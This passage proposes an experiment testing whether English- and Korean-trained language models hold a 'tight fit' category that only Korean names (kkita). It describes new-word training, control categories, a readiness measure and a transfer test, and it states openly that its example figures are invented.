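Combining the first two controls could test whether a model has a category that its language has no word for. This test is a proposal, and the numbers below are invented.

The test uses *kkita*, the Korean verb for tight fits. A researcher trains several models of the same design on English only and several on Korean only, since most large models already know both languages. She writes 400 descriptions of events in each language, giving exact sizes and weights but avoiding *kkita*, *in*, *on*, *tight* and similar words. Each model then learns new words for four categories, each covering half of the events:

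| Category | Examples | Single word |
|---|---|---|
| containment | cassette into its case, apple into a bowl | English *in* |
| tight fit | cassette into its case, ring onto a finger | Korean *kkita* |
| moved object weighs over 40 grams | half of the events of every kind | none in either language |
| random | a random half of the events | none in either language |

All the new words start from the same neutral embedding. The researcher trains each one with 4, 8, 16 or more examples, asking the model whether the word applies to an event. She then tests it on events with new objects. No model can predict membership of the random category, so a score well above 50% there would reveal a flaw in the materials. For the others, she records $n$, the number of examples needed to reach 80% accuracy, and compares the unnamed category with the weight category:

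$$\text{readiness} = \log_2 \frac{n_{\text{weight}}}{n_{\text{unnamed}}}$$

Suppose the models needed these numbers of examples:

| Models | Containment | Tight fit | Over 40 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Korean | 16 | 8 | 128 |

For the English models, the readiness of tight fit is $\log_2(128/16) = 3$, so learning it takes three fewer doublings of the number of examples than learning the arbitrary category. They would seem to have much of the category available without a word for it. Each group of models also needs half as many examples for the category its own language names, which would be an effect of words. If words fixed the models' concepts, the English models would need about 128 examples for tight fit. If words had no effect, the two rows would be the same.

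Training on both languages is necessary because tight fits might be easier or harder to learn than containment, whatever the language. A named category also offers a shortcut, since training can move the new embedding towards that of the existing word. The weight category is a demanding comparison for tight fit because it requires the model to check only one number, while tight fit requires comparing two sizes. An advantage for tight fit would therefore be convincing, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret.

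English has the adjective *tight* and phrases such as "fits snugly", so the models' training text would have included plenty about tight fits. The gaits performed in place, which people grouped together without a single name for them, would be a useful second case.

The researcher should finish with a transfer test. Without training the model further, she could use the new word in a sentence about a pen and its cap, then ask how hard it would be to pull them apart. If the model can only identify which events the word applies to, it has learned a rule for sorting events. If it also predicts that the cap will be hard to pull off, it has connected the new word to other information it has learned about how things fit together.
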